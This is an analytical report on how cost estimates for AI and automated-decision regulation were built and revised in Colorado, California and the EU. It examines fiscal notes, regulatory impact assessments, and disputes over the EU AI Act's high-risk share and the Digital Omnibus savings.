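Halving the lawyer's time accounts for almost 90 percent of the drop. Two Senate committees had amended the bill between the two versions of the fiscal note, and some sections now took effect on January 1, 2027, instead of on signature. But the analysts described the rulemaking in the same words both times, with the same January 1, 2027, deadline and a process they expected to be "extensive". They gave no reason for cutting the staff time.

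The Senate Appropriations Committee was one of two committees that amended the bill, and the revised bill included an appropriation for exactly 0.4 FTE. The committee may have decided how much it was willing to spend, and the estimate may then have been set to match. If so, the $56,286 is a budget rather than a forecast, and researchers will learn little by comparing it with later spending, as with Utah's permit fee. The amounts are small, but the case shows that an estimate can halve in two days while the published description of the work stays the same.

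The analysts still gave no figure for the other costs to the state. They again assumed that the technology office had enough money in its base budget, about seven weeks after the technology committee voted against the office's request.

### Rules without a published business cost

Weiser's department published interim draft rules for SB 26-189 and a separate chatbot law on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. The draft keeps the January 1, 2027 start date. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost companies. Crenshaw asked it to publish one and to give companies at least a year after the final rules to comply. The department had offered only to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations."

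The Chamber wants lighter rules, which gives it a reason to emphasize costs, but its complaint is fair because the fiscal notes leave out what companies spend. California's privacy regulator had to estimate those costs for its rules on similar technology.

The draft also shows why such an analysis would be difficult. The statute's duties depend on whether the software materially influenced a decision. The draft rules presume that it did whenever a decision-maker reviewed the software's output about the person and the decision agreed with it. Suppose a lender's staff decide 10,000 applications a year and agree with the software on 9,000 of them. The presumption would cover all 9,000, though the lender could rebut it with evidence, such as proof that staff had independently reviewed substantial information. The duties could therefore apply to anywhere from a few hundred decisions to 9,000,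 depending on how much evidence the department accepts.

Crenshaw also wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by humans. The legislature's analysts had drawn a similar line in 2024, when they assumed that the first law didn't cover the state's own programmed systems. Two years later, after that law had been replaced, companies and the state were still arguing over where the line was.

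### An estimate for the whole economy

A think tank did publish figures on the first law's private costs. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025) forecast that the law could lead to the loss of tens of thousands of jobs by 2030. The Common Sense Institute published the study in August 2025, the month of the special session. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which calls itself nonpartisan and a "leading voice for free enterprise."

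The researchers used REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy that simulates how a change in costs or investment affects prices, employment and output. The user has to supply the initial change. The researchers had no data on what companies would spend to comply with the law, so they assumed one.

| Group | Assumption | Effect in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers | Venture capital growth falls by 17 percent | 328 fewer jobs |
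| AI developers | Venture capital growth falls by 39.6 percent | 764 fewer jobs |
| Technology sector | Its contribution to growth falls by about 40 percent | 30,359 fewer jobs |
| Six industries that use AI | Production costs rise by 1 percent | Roughly 40,000 fewer jobs |
| Employers' personnel departments | Spending on personnel technology rises by 10 percent | 1,480 fewer jobs |

The venture capital percentages come from a 2018 study of investment in Europe after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. This is evidence from a real regulation, but that regulation governs nearly all use of personal data. Colorado's law dealt with software used in certain important decisions, so its effect on investors might well have been smaller. Young and colleagues called the 764-job result the more likely of the two scenarios.

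The larger figure comes from applying the same 40 percent to the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth, which makes the result about 40 times larger. Nothing in the European study supports doing this. A fall in the average size of venture deals doesn't imply an equal fall in the growth of a sector that also includes large established companies.

The 1 percent rise in production costs is also an assumption, which the researchers called highly conservative. Under that assumption, a clinic with costs of $50 million would spend an extra $500,000 every year, whether or not it used AI for decisions that the law covered. They said they chose 1 percent partly to show that even a small burden could do significant damage. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it means that the 40,000 jobs are not a forecast of the law's effect. The study also cites a Florida estimate that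 assumes a 1 percent loss of productivity.

The summary also mistakenly lists $8.9 billion as lost personal income. In the body of the study, that amount is lost business sales, and lost personal income is $4.1 billion. The researchers acknowledged that the uncertainty was enormous and that they had mostly left out effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

The law's main duties never applied, so neither the study nor the 2024 fiscal note can be tested against its actual cost. The state spent something on preparation, including the half post and cataloging software. The note was right that no appropriation would be needed at first, and legislators later granted almost none of what agencies requested.

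The replacement requires the attorney general to report enforcement actions to the legislature every year from January 2028. Those reports will provide a little more evidence on whether the analysts were right to assume that companies would mostly obey and few new cases would reach the courts.

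## California's automated-decision rules: how an estimate of billions was built and halved

Unlike Colorado's attorney general, California's privacy regulator had to publish an estimate of companies' costs, in a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment. Behnke and colleagues, from a Berkeley consulting firm and California State University, Sacramento, finished it in August 2024. They showed most of their arithmetic, so a reader can recalculate the estimated first-year cost of $3.5 billion and see which inputs are based on data.

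The rules carry out the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 law that gives people rights over the personal information companies hold about them. Voters expanded the law in 2020 and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce its rules. The rules on automated decisions accounted for about a quarter of the estimated cost of the agency's 2024 proposal.

| Part of the proposal | What businesses would have to do | First-year cost |
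| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | Have an independent auditor check each year how they protect personal information | $2.05 billion |
| Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) | Tell people about it, let them opt out and explain how it treated them | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | For example, show people that their opt-out request went through | $369 million |
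| Risk assessments | Weigh the benefits of using personal information against the risks to privacy | $207 million |

### Counting the businesses

The privacy law covers a business that has more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. No list of such businesses exists, so the economists used payroll and industry statistics to estimate that 24,667 California firms met the revenue threshold. They then added all 27,659 smaller firms in industries where a firm might plausibly meet the 100,000 threshold, for a total of 52,326.

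Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that this was probably too high. If firms with fewer than five employees never handled that much data, the number of small firms would drop to about 5,500 and the total to about 30,000. That assumption would cut the cost of the risk assessment and ADMT rules by roughly two-fifths, but would hardly change the cost of the audits, which mostly applied to larger firms.

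An earlier estimate was based on far more businesses. In 2019 the same consulting firm assessed the original privacy law for the state's attorney general and put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion. It expected firms with fewer than 20 employees to spend about $50,000 each and firms with more than 500 to spend about $2 million. The 52,326 businesses in the 2024 count would have to spend more than $1 million each, on average, to reach $55 billion, and more than half of them are small. Voters raised the data threshold from 50,000 consumers to 100,000 in 2020, which explains part of the gap. But even the 2024 count was probably too high, so the 2019 estimate appears to have included far too many businesses.

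### Where the hours came from

The economists estimated that risk assessments would cost each firm $6,768, based on 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour. The hourly rate is the simple average of three California wages: $25.91 for office staff, $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers. The 120 hours came from conversations with people in the industry.

A complete risk assessment usually takes several people months. The economists counted only the work of organizing and recording information, reasoning that laws against unfair business practices already require companies to weigh harm to consumers against benefits. They also counted only one assessment per firm, although some firms would need several. These choices affect the estimate more than the assumed wage does. If lawyers did half the work, the estimate would rise only to about $8,100.

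The evidence for the ADMT hours is thinner. The economists assumed that a business would need about a quarter of a year to comply, with someone working four to six hours a day for 60 working days, or 240 to 360 hours in total. At a software developer's hourly wage of $91.14, that costs $21,874 to $32,810 per firm. The economists based the hours on their own understanding of what the rules added, compared with what industry experts had told them about audits and risk assessments. They priced every hour at a developer's wage, though the draft rules also called for policies, staff training and checks for discrimination.

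The audit figures came from industry experts, who suggested 750 hours at $75 an hour for firms with less than $100 million in revenue, 1,000 hours at $150 for firms with up to $1 billion, and 1,250 hours at $290 for the largest. The economists assumed that an audit would cost 30 percent less at firms that already used a standard security framework. On the experts' advice, they put the share of such firms at 10, 20 and 50 percent in the three size groups.

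### Averaging three scenarios

The economists had no data on how many covered businesses used ADMT in the ways the draft rules regulated. They calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of businesses, did the same for risk assessments, and averaged the three results for their main estimate.

| Share of covered businesses | Businesses | Risk assessments | ADMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent | 13,082 | $89 million | $358 million |
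| 50 percent | 26,163 | $177 million | $715 million |
| 100 percent | 52,326 | $354 million | $1.43 billion |
| Average | 30,524 | $207 million | $835 million |

Averaging the scenarios is the same as assuming that 58 percent of businesses are covered, a figure nobody had argued for. The average would be a reasonable best guess if the three scenarios were equally likely, but the economists gave no reason to think they were. The result also depends on which scenarios they included. Adding a fourth at 10 percent would have lowered the ADMT estimate to about $660 million.

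For risk assessments, the average also conflicts with the economists' reasoning. They wrote that nearly all covered businesses would meet at least one of the criteria, which include selling personal information and handling sensitive data. The natural central estimate would therefore have been $354 million, the figure for full coverage.

The case is less clear for ADMT. The 2024 draft covered profiling for targeted advertising and software that only helped a person decide, so the true share of businesses affected could have been high. If every covered business had to comply with both sets of rules, the first-year total would be about $4.2 billion.

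The table also understates the uncertainty because it uses the midpoint, 300 hours, in every ADMT scenario. Combining the fewest hours with the lowest coverage gives $286 million, and combining the most hours with full coverage gives $1.72 billion. Legislators and businesses would have learned more from this sixfold range than from the single figure of $835 million. The economists published the scenarios but used only the average in their model of the state economy and in the headline total.

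### Objections from the state and from business

The California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method and did not object to the hours, the wages or the number of businesses. It objected to the results the economists got when they put the costs and benefits into their economic model. The model projected that state revenue would eventually rise by $6 billion, which the assessment described as 0.3 percent. That would imply a state budget of about $2 trillion, but $6 billion is 2 to 3 percent of revenue. The department also asked why privacy rules would eventually raise investment across the state by nearly 36 percent.

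Genest and Williams (2024), two consultants commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* that the cost estimate was far too low. They pointed out that the wages used in the estimate left out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which together with overtime add 30 percent or more. They calculated that raising pay rates by 30 percent would add over $1 billion to the first-year cost.

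The point about benefits is correct, but it applies only to work that companies do with their own staff. That work accounts for about $2.4 billion of the $3.5 billion, so the adjustment is closer to $700 million. For the adjustment to exceed $1 billion, the rates for outside auditors would have to rise too, and Genest and Williams's only support for that was that those rates looked low to them.

Hiring outsiders would raise the cost more. Many small firms have no compliance officer and would probably pay outsiders to do the work. At $150 an hour, the rate the economists used for outside auditors of mid-sized firms, a risk assessment would cost $18,000 instead of $6,768. With full coverage as well, the first-year cost of risk assessments would be about $940 million, more than four times the official estimate.

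Genest and Williams also objected that the assessment left out tens of thousands of companies outside the state that sell to Californians, whose costs they thought could add several billion dollars. Behnke and colleagues had excluded these companies because state law requires an assessment of the effect on California businesses. Both positions are reasonable, but anyone comparing this estimate with one for another state's law needs to know that the California figure covers only firms with a physical presence in the state.

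The consultants' strongest objection to the ADMT estimate was to its figure for costs after the first year. When a person opts out, the company has to make the decision another way, usually by paying someone to do it. The economists assumed that later years would cost 30 percent as much as the first, or about $8,200 per firm, declining to 15 percent, or about $4,100. That calculation doesn't depend on how many people opt out. Colorado's method for probation scores, which started from the number of people likely to challenge them, would have suited a bank that makes thousands of automated loan decisions.

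Genest and Williams also found an inconsistency in the baseline. The economists assumed, when estimating the cost of risk assessments, that companies were already doing most of the work under existing law. But when estimating the benefits, they credited the new risk assessments and audits with preventing a large share of cybercrime. If companies already do the work, most of its benefits belong in the baseline too.

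### What the 2025 revision changed

The agency's board voted unanimously on May 1, 2025 to put out a narrower draft for comment, with rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that its chair, Jennifer Urban, described as "cut to the bone." National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that the agency expected first-year costs to fall by 64 percent, or about $2.25 billion, and ADMT costs by 83 percent. The new draft defined ADMT as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so software that only informs a person's decision no longer counted. It also dropped behavioral advertising, the monitoring of public places and the training of AI models from the ADMT rules.

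The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules in July. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the reasons the ten-year cost estimate had halved, some of which are changes to the rules and others changes to the estimate itself.

The table shows where the savings came from. The 2025 figures are the agency's. The 2024 figures are estimates based on the assumption that costs after the first year fell evenly from 30 to 15 percent of the first-year cost, which reproduces the published total almost exactly.

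| Part | Ten-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, final rules | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.21 billion | $3.44 billion | −$2.77 billion |
| ADMT | $2.52 billion | $0.45 billion | −$2.08 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.63 billion | $0.62 billion | Almost none |
| Updates to existing rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion | −$0.04 billion |
| Total | $9.73 billion | $4.83 billion | −$4.89 billion |

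The drop in ADMT costs comes entirely from a lower estimate of the number of firms affected. The agency now expected 10 percent of covered businesses, or 5,233 firms, to have to comply, down from 58 percent. That is a fall of 83 percent, the same as the reported saving, so the estimated cost per firm cannot have changed much. It probably should have fallen, because the agency had also deleted a requirement to test certain technologies for discrimination and simplified the notices that companies must give.

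The size of the saving depends on how the 2024 assessment averaged its scenarios. The same new rules would have saved 60 percent if the economists had used the 25 percent scenario as their main estimate, and 90 percent if they had used full coverage. The later 10 percent figure rests on the agency's "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use ADMT, not on a survey. Narrowing the definition must have reduced coverage a great deal, but nobody can tell how much of the fall from 58 to 10 percent came from the new definition and how much from a different guess.

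The estimate also doesn't account for companies changing their practices to fall outside the new definition. A business may no longer be using ADMT under the rules if an employee with real authority over the decision reviews each of the software's outputs. It would save the cost of notices and opt-outs but spend more on staff. EPA missed the same kind of response when car plants reformulated their paint. Colorado's draft rules would make this harder because of their presumption about decisions that match the software's output.

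The estimated cost of audits fell for two main reasons, which contributed about $1.4 billion each. First, the agency changed the rules, dropping some explanations and a report to the company's board, and judged that this would cut the hours by 25 percent. Second, it corrected the baseline, which lowered the estimate without making audits cheaper for any company. Existing law already requires reasonable security, so the agency decided that every business should be using a security framework, and it gave all of them the 30 percent discount that the 2024 assessment had given only to some.

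The correction is consistent with the economists' general assumption that companies obey existing law, but it probably misstates what companies will pay. The industry experts had said that only 10 percent of firms with under $100 million in revenue used such a framework. The other 90 percent may have to pay the full cost of an audit and also catch up with the older law, as companies did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

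The agency also said it had reduced the number of firms doing risk assessments by 2 percent and the hours by 10 percent. Those cuts should have lowered the ten-year cost by about 12 percent, but the cost barely changed. An update for higher wages and prices may explain some of the difference.

About a quarter of the first-year saving came from postponing audits. The draft had required all audits within two years of the rules taking effect. Under the final rules, businesses with more than $100 million in revenue must certify their first audit by April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and the rest by April 2030. This moved about $540 million in audit costs for the 18,409 businesses below $100 million out of the first year. Without the delay, first-year costs would have fallen by about 48 percent instead of 64. The ten-year total is a better measure of how much the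 rules changed, but more than a quarter of that reduction comes from the corrected baseline.

The forecast of job losses barely changed when the cost estimate fell. In 2024 the economists expected a loss of 98,000 jobs in the first year because, in their model, a direct cost of $3.5 billion would reduce investment by $31 billion. After the estimate of first-year costs fell by nearly two-thirds, the agency lowered the expected job loss only to 92,000. When the board approved the rules, the California Chamber of Commerce called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and cited its forecast of tens of thousands of lost jobs. A forecast that hardly responds to such a large change in its main input is weak evidence for the Chamber's position and for the agency's forecast of 358,000 new jobs by 2037.

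The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, has a similar problem. It lists a ten-year cost of $4.8 billion for the final rules and $7.8 billion for the less strict of two alternatives. Most likely, the agency updated its estimate for the rules but kept older figures for the alternatives. An official who relied on the form would conclude that looser rules would cost businesses more.

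### The $282 billion of benefits

The same form lists $282 billion in benefits over ten years, almost 60 times the cost. All of that is cybercrime losses that the agency expects audits and risk assessments to prevent. The total includes no benefits from the ADMT rules, because the economists had no data for valuing what people gain from an explanation or an opt-out. It can't be used to judge whether those rules are worth their cost.

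For each future year, the 2024 assessment used this calculation:

*avoided losses = projected losses reported to the FBI × 5 × 12.6 percent*

The economists projected that seven kinds of cybercrime would cause $105.2 billion in reported losses in California in 2036. They multiplied that figure by five because the FBI had found that only about 20 percent of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. They assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the losses, for a benefit of $66.3 billion in that year alone.

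Genest and Williams found an error in how the projection calculated growth rates. Losses from fraud using compromised business email accounts rose by about 358 percent between 2016 and 2023. The economists behind the projection divided that by eight years to get 44.8 percent a year, then compounded it into the future. But growth of 44.8 percent a year would have multiplied losses by 13 over those seven years, and they multiplied by less than five. The correct rate is 24.3 percent. After correcting the rates for all seven crimes, Genest and Williams projected reported losses of $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion.

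The consultants were working for opponents of the rules, but their arithmetic is correct, and anyone can check it. They put the corrected benefit for 2036 at $6.7 billion. The economists' own formula gives $5.8 billion.

Genest and Williams also objected to the multipliers. Ransomware made up only 1 percent of the reported losses in 2023, so its reporting rate may be a poor guide to the rates for other crimes. The 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey of organizations that had suffered data breaches. Breaches cost 12.6 percent more than average at organizations with a high level of noncompliance with regulations. Those organizations may differ from others in many ways, and the comparison doesn't measure the effect of starting audits. Genest and Williams also reported that a 2022 study in the assessment's own bibliography had found no evidence that strong cybersecurity auditing led to fewer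 successful attacks.

The rules could still be worth their cost after the growth rate is corrected. Under the 2024 estimate, businesses would spend about $460 million on them in 2036. Corrected crime losses that year would be $46 billion, including unreported ones, so preventing 1 percent of them would cover that spending. The main disagreement is over whether compulsory audits prevent any crime that companies would not have prevented anyway. Genest and Williams thought that companies facing enormous losses would improve their security without new rules, which seems right for large firms and less certain for small ones.

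The revision raised the estimated ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion, although the rules had become weaker and would take effect later. The California Privacy Protection Agency attributed the increase to continued growth in avoided losses after the audits were fully in place. Most of it probably comes from moving the ten-year period from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which dropped a year with $1.5 billion in benefits and added one with $111 billion. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how fast cybercrime is forecast to grow.

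### The first chance to check the numbers

The actual costs are not yet known. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), companies had to start doing risk assessments in January 2026, and the ADMT rules apply from January 1, 2027. The first filings are due by April 1, 2028.

Those filings could settle the most uncertain input. Each business must report how many risk assessments it carried out for each type of activity, including the use of ADMT for significant decisions. The agency will be able to count the businesses that report this use and compare the total with its forecast of 5,233. It will have to exclude companies based elsewhere, as the forecast did, and some businesses that should file probably won't. The filings won't include how many hours the work took, so checking the cost per firm would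 still require a survey.

The agency may struggle to use the data. It expected one half-time analyst to review annual submissions from more than 52,000 businesses, which allows a little over a minute for each.

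## The EU AI Act: disputes over how many systems are high-risk

California's regulator cut its estimate of the cost of automated-decision rules by 83 percent when it lowered the share of businesses it expected would have to comply. Cost estimates for the European Union's AI Act depend just as heavily on the share of AI systems that are high-risk, which face the law's strictest duties because of where people use them. The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. High-risk systems include AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices, and AI with certain listed uses, such as deciding who gets into a school.

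The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the Act in April 2021 along with a study of the likely cost. A team led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, carried out the study for the Commission. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that complying with the law would cost €29,277 a year for an average high-risk system.

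### The cost of one system

The researchers started from five requirements the Commission had proposed in 2020. They broke each one into tasks, such as labelling data or holding meetings, and took a standard time for each task from tables the German government uses. They valued each hour at €32, the average labor cost in the EU's information and communications sector, then added the cost of purchases and part of a data scientist's salary.

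| Requirement | Cost | What the money pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | €2,763 | 86 hours of staff time |
| Documents and records | €4,390 | 37 hours, plus 5 percent of a data scientist's year |
| Information for users | €3,627 | 113 hours |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | 27 hours, software, and 10 percent of a data scientist's year |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | 79 hours, outside security tests, and 5 percent of a data scientist's year |
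| Total | €29,277 | |

At a workshop, most of the experts told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling that rate would raise the total to about €40,300. The estimate also leaves out lawyers' and consultants' fees because the researchers thought they would vary too much between companies. Many companies had said they would need outside legal advice for every part of compliance. Lawyers' rates started at €250 an hour, so 40 hours would add €10,000, nearly as much as the table's total for staff time.

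Renda and colleagues compared the €29,277 compliance cost with the €170,000 cost of developing a reference system. They applied the resulting 17 percent to all high-risk AI, so a system that costs twice as much to develop counts as two units and has twice the compliance cost.

The 17 percent estimate holds only if compliance costs fall in proportion to a system's price. The researchers found prices for custom AI ranging from about €5,000 to €250,000. For a system at the low end, 17 percent is €861, which pays for 27 hours of work at €32 an hour. A developer would struggle to learn the rules, document the system and test it in that time, so the estimate is probably too low for cheap systems.

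### From one system to the whole economy

The estimate for the EU comes from one multiplication:

*yearly cost = spending on AI × high-risk share × 17.2 percent × (1 − share of the work that companies already do)*

For 2025, Renda and colleagues multiplied €66.3 billion in spending by 10 percent, 17.2 percent and 1 − 0.36 to get €726 million. Only the 17.2 percent came from their analysis of tasks. The spending figure was 22 percent of one market research firm's global forecast. Another firm's forecast was less than half as large and gave €347 million. The 10 percent, the share of systems counted as high-risk, was an assumption, and they wrote that "the actual proportion is unknown."

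The deduction for existing work was also largely an assumption. The researchers ranked 17 sectors by how much data they used and assumed the top one, information technology, could avoid half the cost. This gave an average saving of about 9 percent across all sectors in 2020. They then assumed the other sectors would catch up, which raised the average to 36 percent by 2025.

But part of that catching up is companies learning what the new law requires, and what they spend on this is a cost of the law that does not belong in the baseline. If the deduction had stayed at 9 percent, the 2025 estimate would have been about €1.0 billion.

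Before selling a high-risk system, a developer also needs a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the rules. Renda and colleagues assumed that an independent body would examine every system, at €16,800 to €23,000 each. These assessments added €727 million to their estimate, bringing the total for 2025 to €1.45 billion. The Act lets some developers do the check themselves, so the €727 million is probably too high.

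The European Commission's own estimates were lower. Its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists a one-time cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, a recurring cost of €5,000 to €8,000, and a verification cost of €3,000 to €7,500. The top of these ranges adds up to €22,500, less than half the total from the study's figures before any deduction for existing work. For the whole EU, the Commission estimated €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

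### How €31 billion came out of the same study

The best-known figure on the Act's cost is many times larger. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and predicted that investment in AI would fall by almost 20 percent. Mueller worked from the CEPS study's numbers and was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law.

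This table adds up the study's yearly EU estimates for 2021 to 2025, using the larger market forecast, and shows how such a figure could arise.

| What the estimate covers | Cost over five years |
| --- | --- |
| All AI systems, with no deduction for existing work | €31.3 billion |
| Only the 10 percent assumed to be high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| The same, after deducting existing work | €2.4 billion |
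| The same, plus an independent assessment of each system | €4.4 billion |

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller's €31 billion estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems to all AI. This is correct and accounts for most of the gap. CEPS also objected that Mueller had ignored the work companies already did, which is right in principle, though nobody had measured how much work that was. The €31 billion is about seven times the study's full estimate, which includes conformity assessments.

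The study's conclusion contributed to the mistake by putting the cost of the proposed law at roughly 17 percent of "total AI investment cost", without limiting this to high-risk systems. DataGuidance, a news service, made the same error in its headline *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. With a 10 percent high-risk share, the cost before any deduction would be 1.7 percent of total AI investment.

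Mueller also argued that the Act would treat more than a third of the economy outside finance as high-risk. CEPS replied, again correctly, that the law covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, the draft covered AI that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not every program a school might use.

Neither five-year estimate came true, because no high-risk duties applied in the EU before the end of 2025. Renda and colleagues had expected the rules to apply from 2022, and Mueller's figure covered much the same period.

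### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller also estimated that a small or mid-sized firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of that is for a quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it designs, tests and maintains its products. The Act requires one from providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market.

The study's figures for this came mainly from two interviews with a health software specialist at Philips, who drew on experience with the EU's rules for medical devices. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey on the figures at a workshop called them the most realistic. For a company with 100 employees, setting up a new system and getting one product through it would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep would cost another €71,400 a year, most of it for one full-time employee.

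Mueller's figure accurately reports the top of the study's first-year range for a company of that size, €264,400 to €401,450. CEPS wrote that Mueller had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400, but the study had done the same addition.

The figure is misleading in other ways, because it is the first-year cost for a company with no quality management system. The study's range for a company with 50 employees was €216,000 to €319,000. Mueller described the cost as falling on a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system, but a firm that only buys and uses one does not need to set up a quality management system. He calculated that €400,000 would take about 40 percent of a small company's profits. In later years, upkeep would take about 7 percent.

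The Commission argued that these costs should not count. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". The evidence for this baseline is uneven. Renda and colleagues had heard from experts that most established medical device companies had such systems. They also wrote that smaller firms were less likely to have one, and that many companies in lightly regulated industries might need to make a large one-time investment. The Commission's argument is therefore stronger for an established maker of medical scanners than for a start-up selling recruitment software.

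Even a company that already has a quality management system would have to adapt it to the Act and get it audited. Renda and colleagues estimate that this would cost €117,750 to €174,800, including the review of one product. So leaving the cost out is hard to justify even if the Commission was right about how many companies had these systems.

The study's EU total also omits these costs, because it assumes that every high-risk system gets a one-off product examination instead. Experts told the researchers that independent assessors rarely, if ever, examined software that way.

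In 2025 the Commission calculated that up to 7,425 companies might be providers of high-risk systems. If half of them needed a new quality management system, the other half needed an upgrade, and all resembled the 100-person company, the one-time cost would be €1.2 billion to €1.9 billion. The true figure could be well below that because many of the companies would be smaller, but it would still be large compared with the €100 million to €500 million a year that the Commission had previously estimated for compliance.

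Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, warned that having to build a quality management system from scratch could hold back start-ups. Voss compared the omission to the EU's 2016 privacy law, whose impact assessment had estimated the savings from a single set of rules but not companies' compliance costs. The consulting firm Intellera (2022) also estimated small firms' costs, but its estimate built on the CEPS study and so offers little independent evidence.

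### What the high-risk share does to the total

Mueller and the Commission disagreed about quality management systems, but Mueller told reporters that the debate came down to "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk." The table shows how the study's estimate for 2025 changes with that fraction. The first two cost columns cover the five requirements, after deducting work already being done. The last column adds the cost of an independent assessment of every high-risk system.

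| High-risk share | Smaller market forecast | Larger market forecast | Larger forecast, with assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | €0.17 billion | €0.36 billion | €0.73 billion |
| 10 percent | €0.35 billion | €0.73 billion | €1.45 billion |
| 15 percent | €0.52 billion | €1.09 billion | €2.18 billion |
| 35 percent | €1.22 billion | €2.54 billion | €5.09 billion |
| 100 percent | €3.47 billion | €7.26 billion | €14.5 billion |

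The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to be high-risk. That range alone makes the highest estimate three times the lowest. The 35 percent row is close to Mueller's share of the economy, though it treats every AI system in those sectors as high-risk.

The share can also mean two things. The Commission's 5 to 15 percent is a share of AI applications, while the study's formula needs a share of spending. The two match only if high-risk systems cost the same on average as others. If a tenth of systems are high-risk and each costs twice as much as an ordinary one, they make up 18 percent of spending, and the estimate should be 82 percent higher than one based on 10 percent.

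Companies can also change the share of systems that are high-risk. Some told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid building regulated systems. That would lower the compliance cost, but some useful products would never get built, a loss the estimate does not include.

In November 2025, the Commission was still using its 2021 range of 5 to 15 percent in new calculations, rather than a count of real systems. Real systems were hard to classify because companies and officials did not yet agree on where the boundaries were. The Commission was still writing guidelines on what counts as high-risk, including what makes software a "safety component" of a product. In a panel of small and mid-sized firms, 30 percent named uncertainty about which rules applied as a difficulty. A provider can also conclude that its system is exempt because the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. Two people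 could therefore classify the same list of systems and get different high-risk shares.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) started with 1.65 million companies that have at least ten employees. Survey data showed that 13.5 percent of such companies used AI. The Commission then assumed that a third of those also developed AI and that 10 percent of the developers had a high-risk system, which gives 7,425 companies.

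But if 10 percent of systems are high-risk, more than 10 percent of developers may be affected, because a company with several systems is more likely to have at least one that is high-risk. If each developer had three systems, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being high-risk, 27 percent of developers, or about 20,000 companies, would be affected.

### Costs that the 2021 estimates missed

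Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would regulate only products sold to end users. During negotiations, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which chatbots and many other products run on. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and their cost falls on a small number of companies.

Lawmakers also added an AI literacy duty that covers far more companies. Since February 2025, any organization that provides or uses AI has had to make sure its staff know enough about it. The Commission did not cost this duty in 2021 because it was not in the draft. In 2025, the Commission estimated the cost at up to €223 million a year, which is within its range for all the duties on providers of high-risk systems. The 2021 estimate went out of date when the text changed, as the Kansas fiscal notes on amended bills did, but here the change made the law more expensive.

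The Commission's 2021 estimate assumed that technical standards would be available, but they were late. European standards bodies write them to turn general requirements such as "accuracy" into specific tests, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Renda and colleagues had warned that without settled requirements and tests it was "almost futile" to estimate the one-time cost of adjusting. They also expected assessments to be expensive at first, because few bodies were qualified to do them and many companies would apply at once. US companies faced a similar shortage of experienced auditors after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

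The 2021 impact assessment allowed for 1 to 25 full-time enforcement staff in each member state, or 27 to 675 across the EU, plus five at EU level. The national range was too wide to be much help in budgeting, and the EU figure soon looked small. In 2025 the Commission proposed that its AI Office supervise more of the systems built on general-purpose models, and estimated that this work and a new testing program would need 53 more people.

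### The savings from the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill to change the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), mainly because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the law. The EU adopted the bill in June 2026, weeks before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. It moved the duties for listed uses, such as school admissions, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

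The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a separate figure of "up to €5 billion" by 2029 for a wider package of changes to digital laws. The estimate for AI has five parts.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €223 million |
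| Delay the high-risk duties until standards are ready | 34 percent of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move some supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer staff × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
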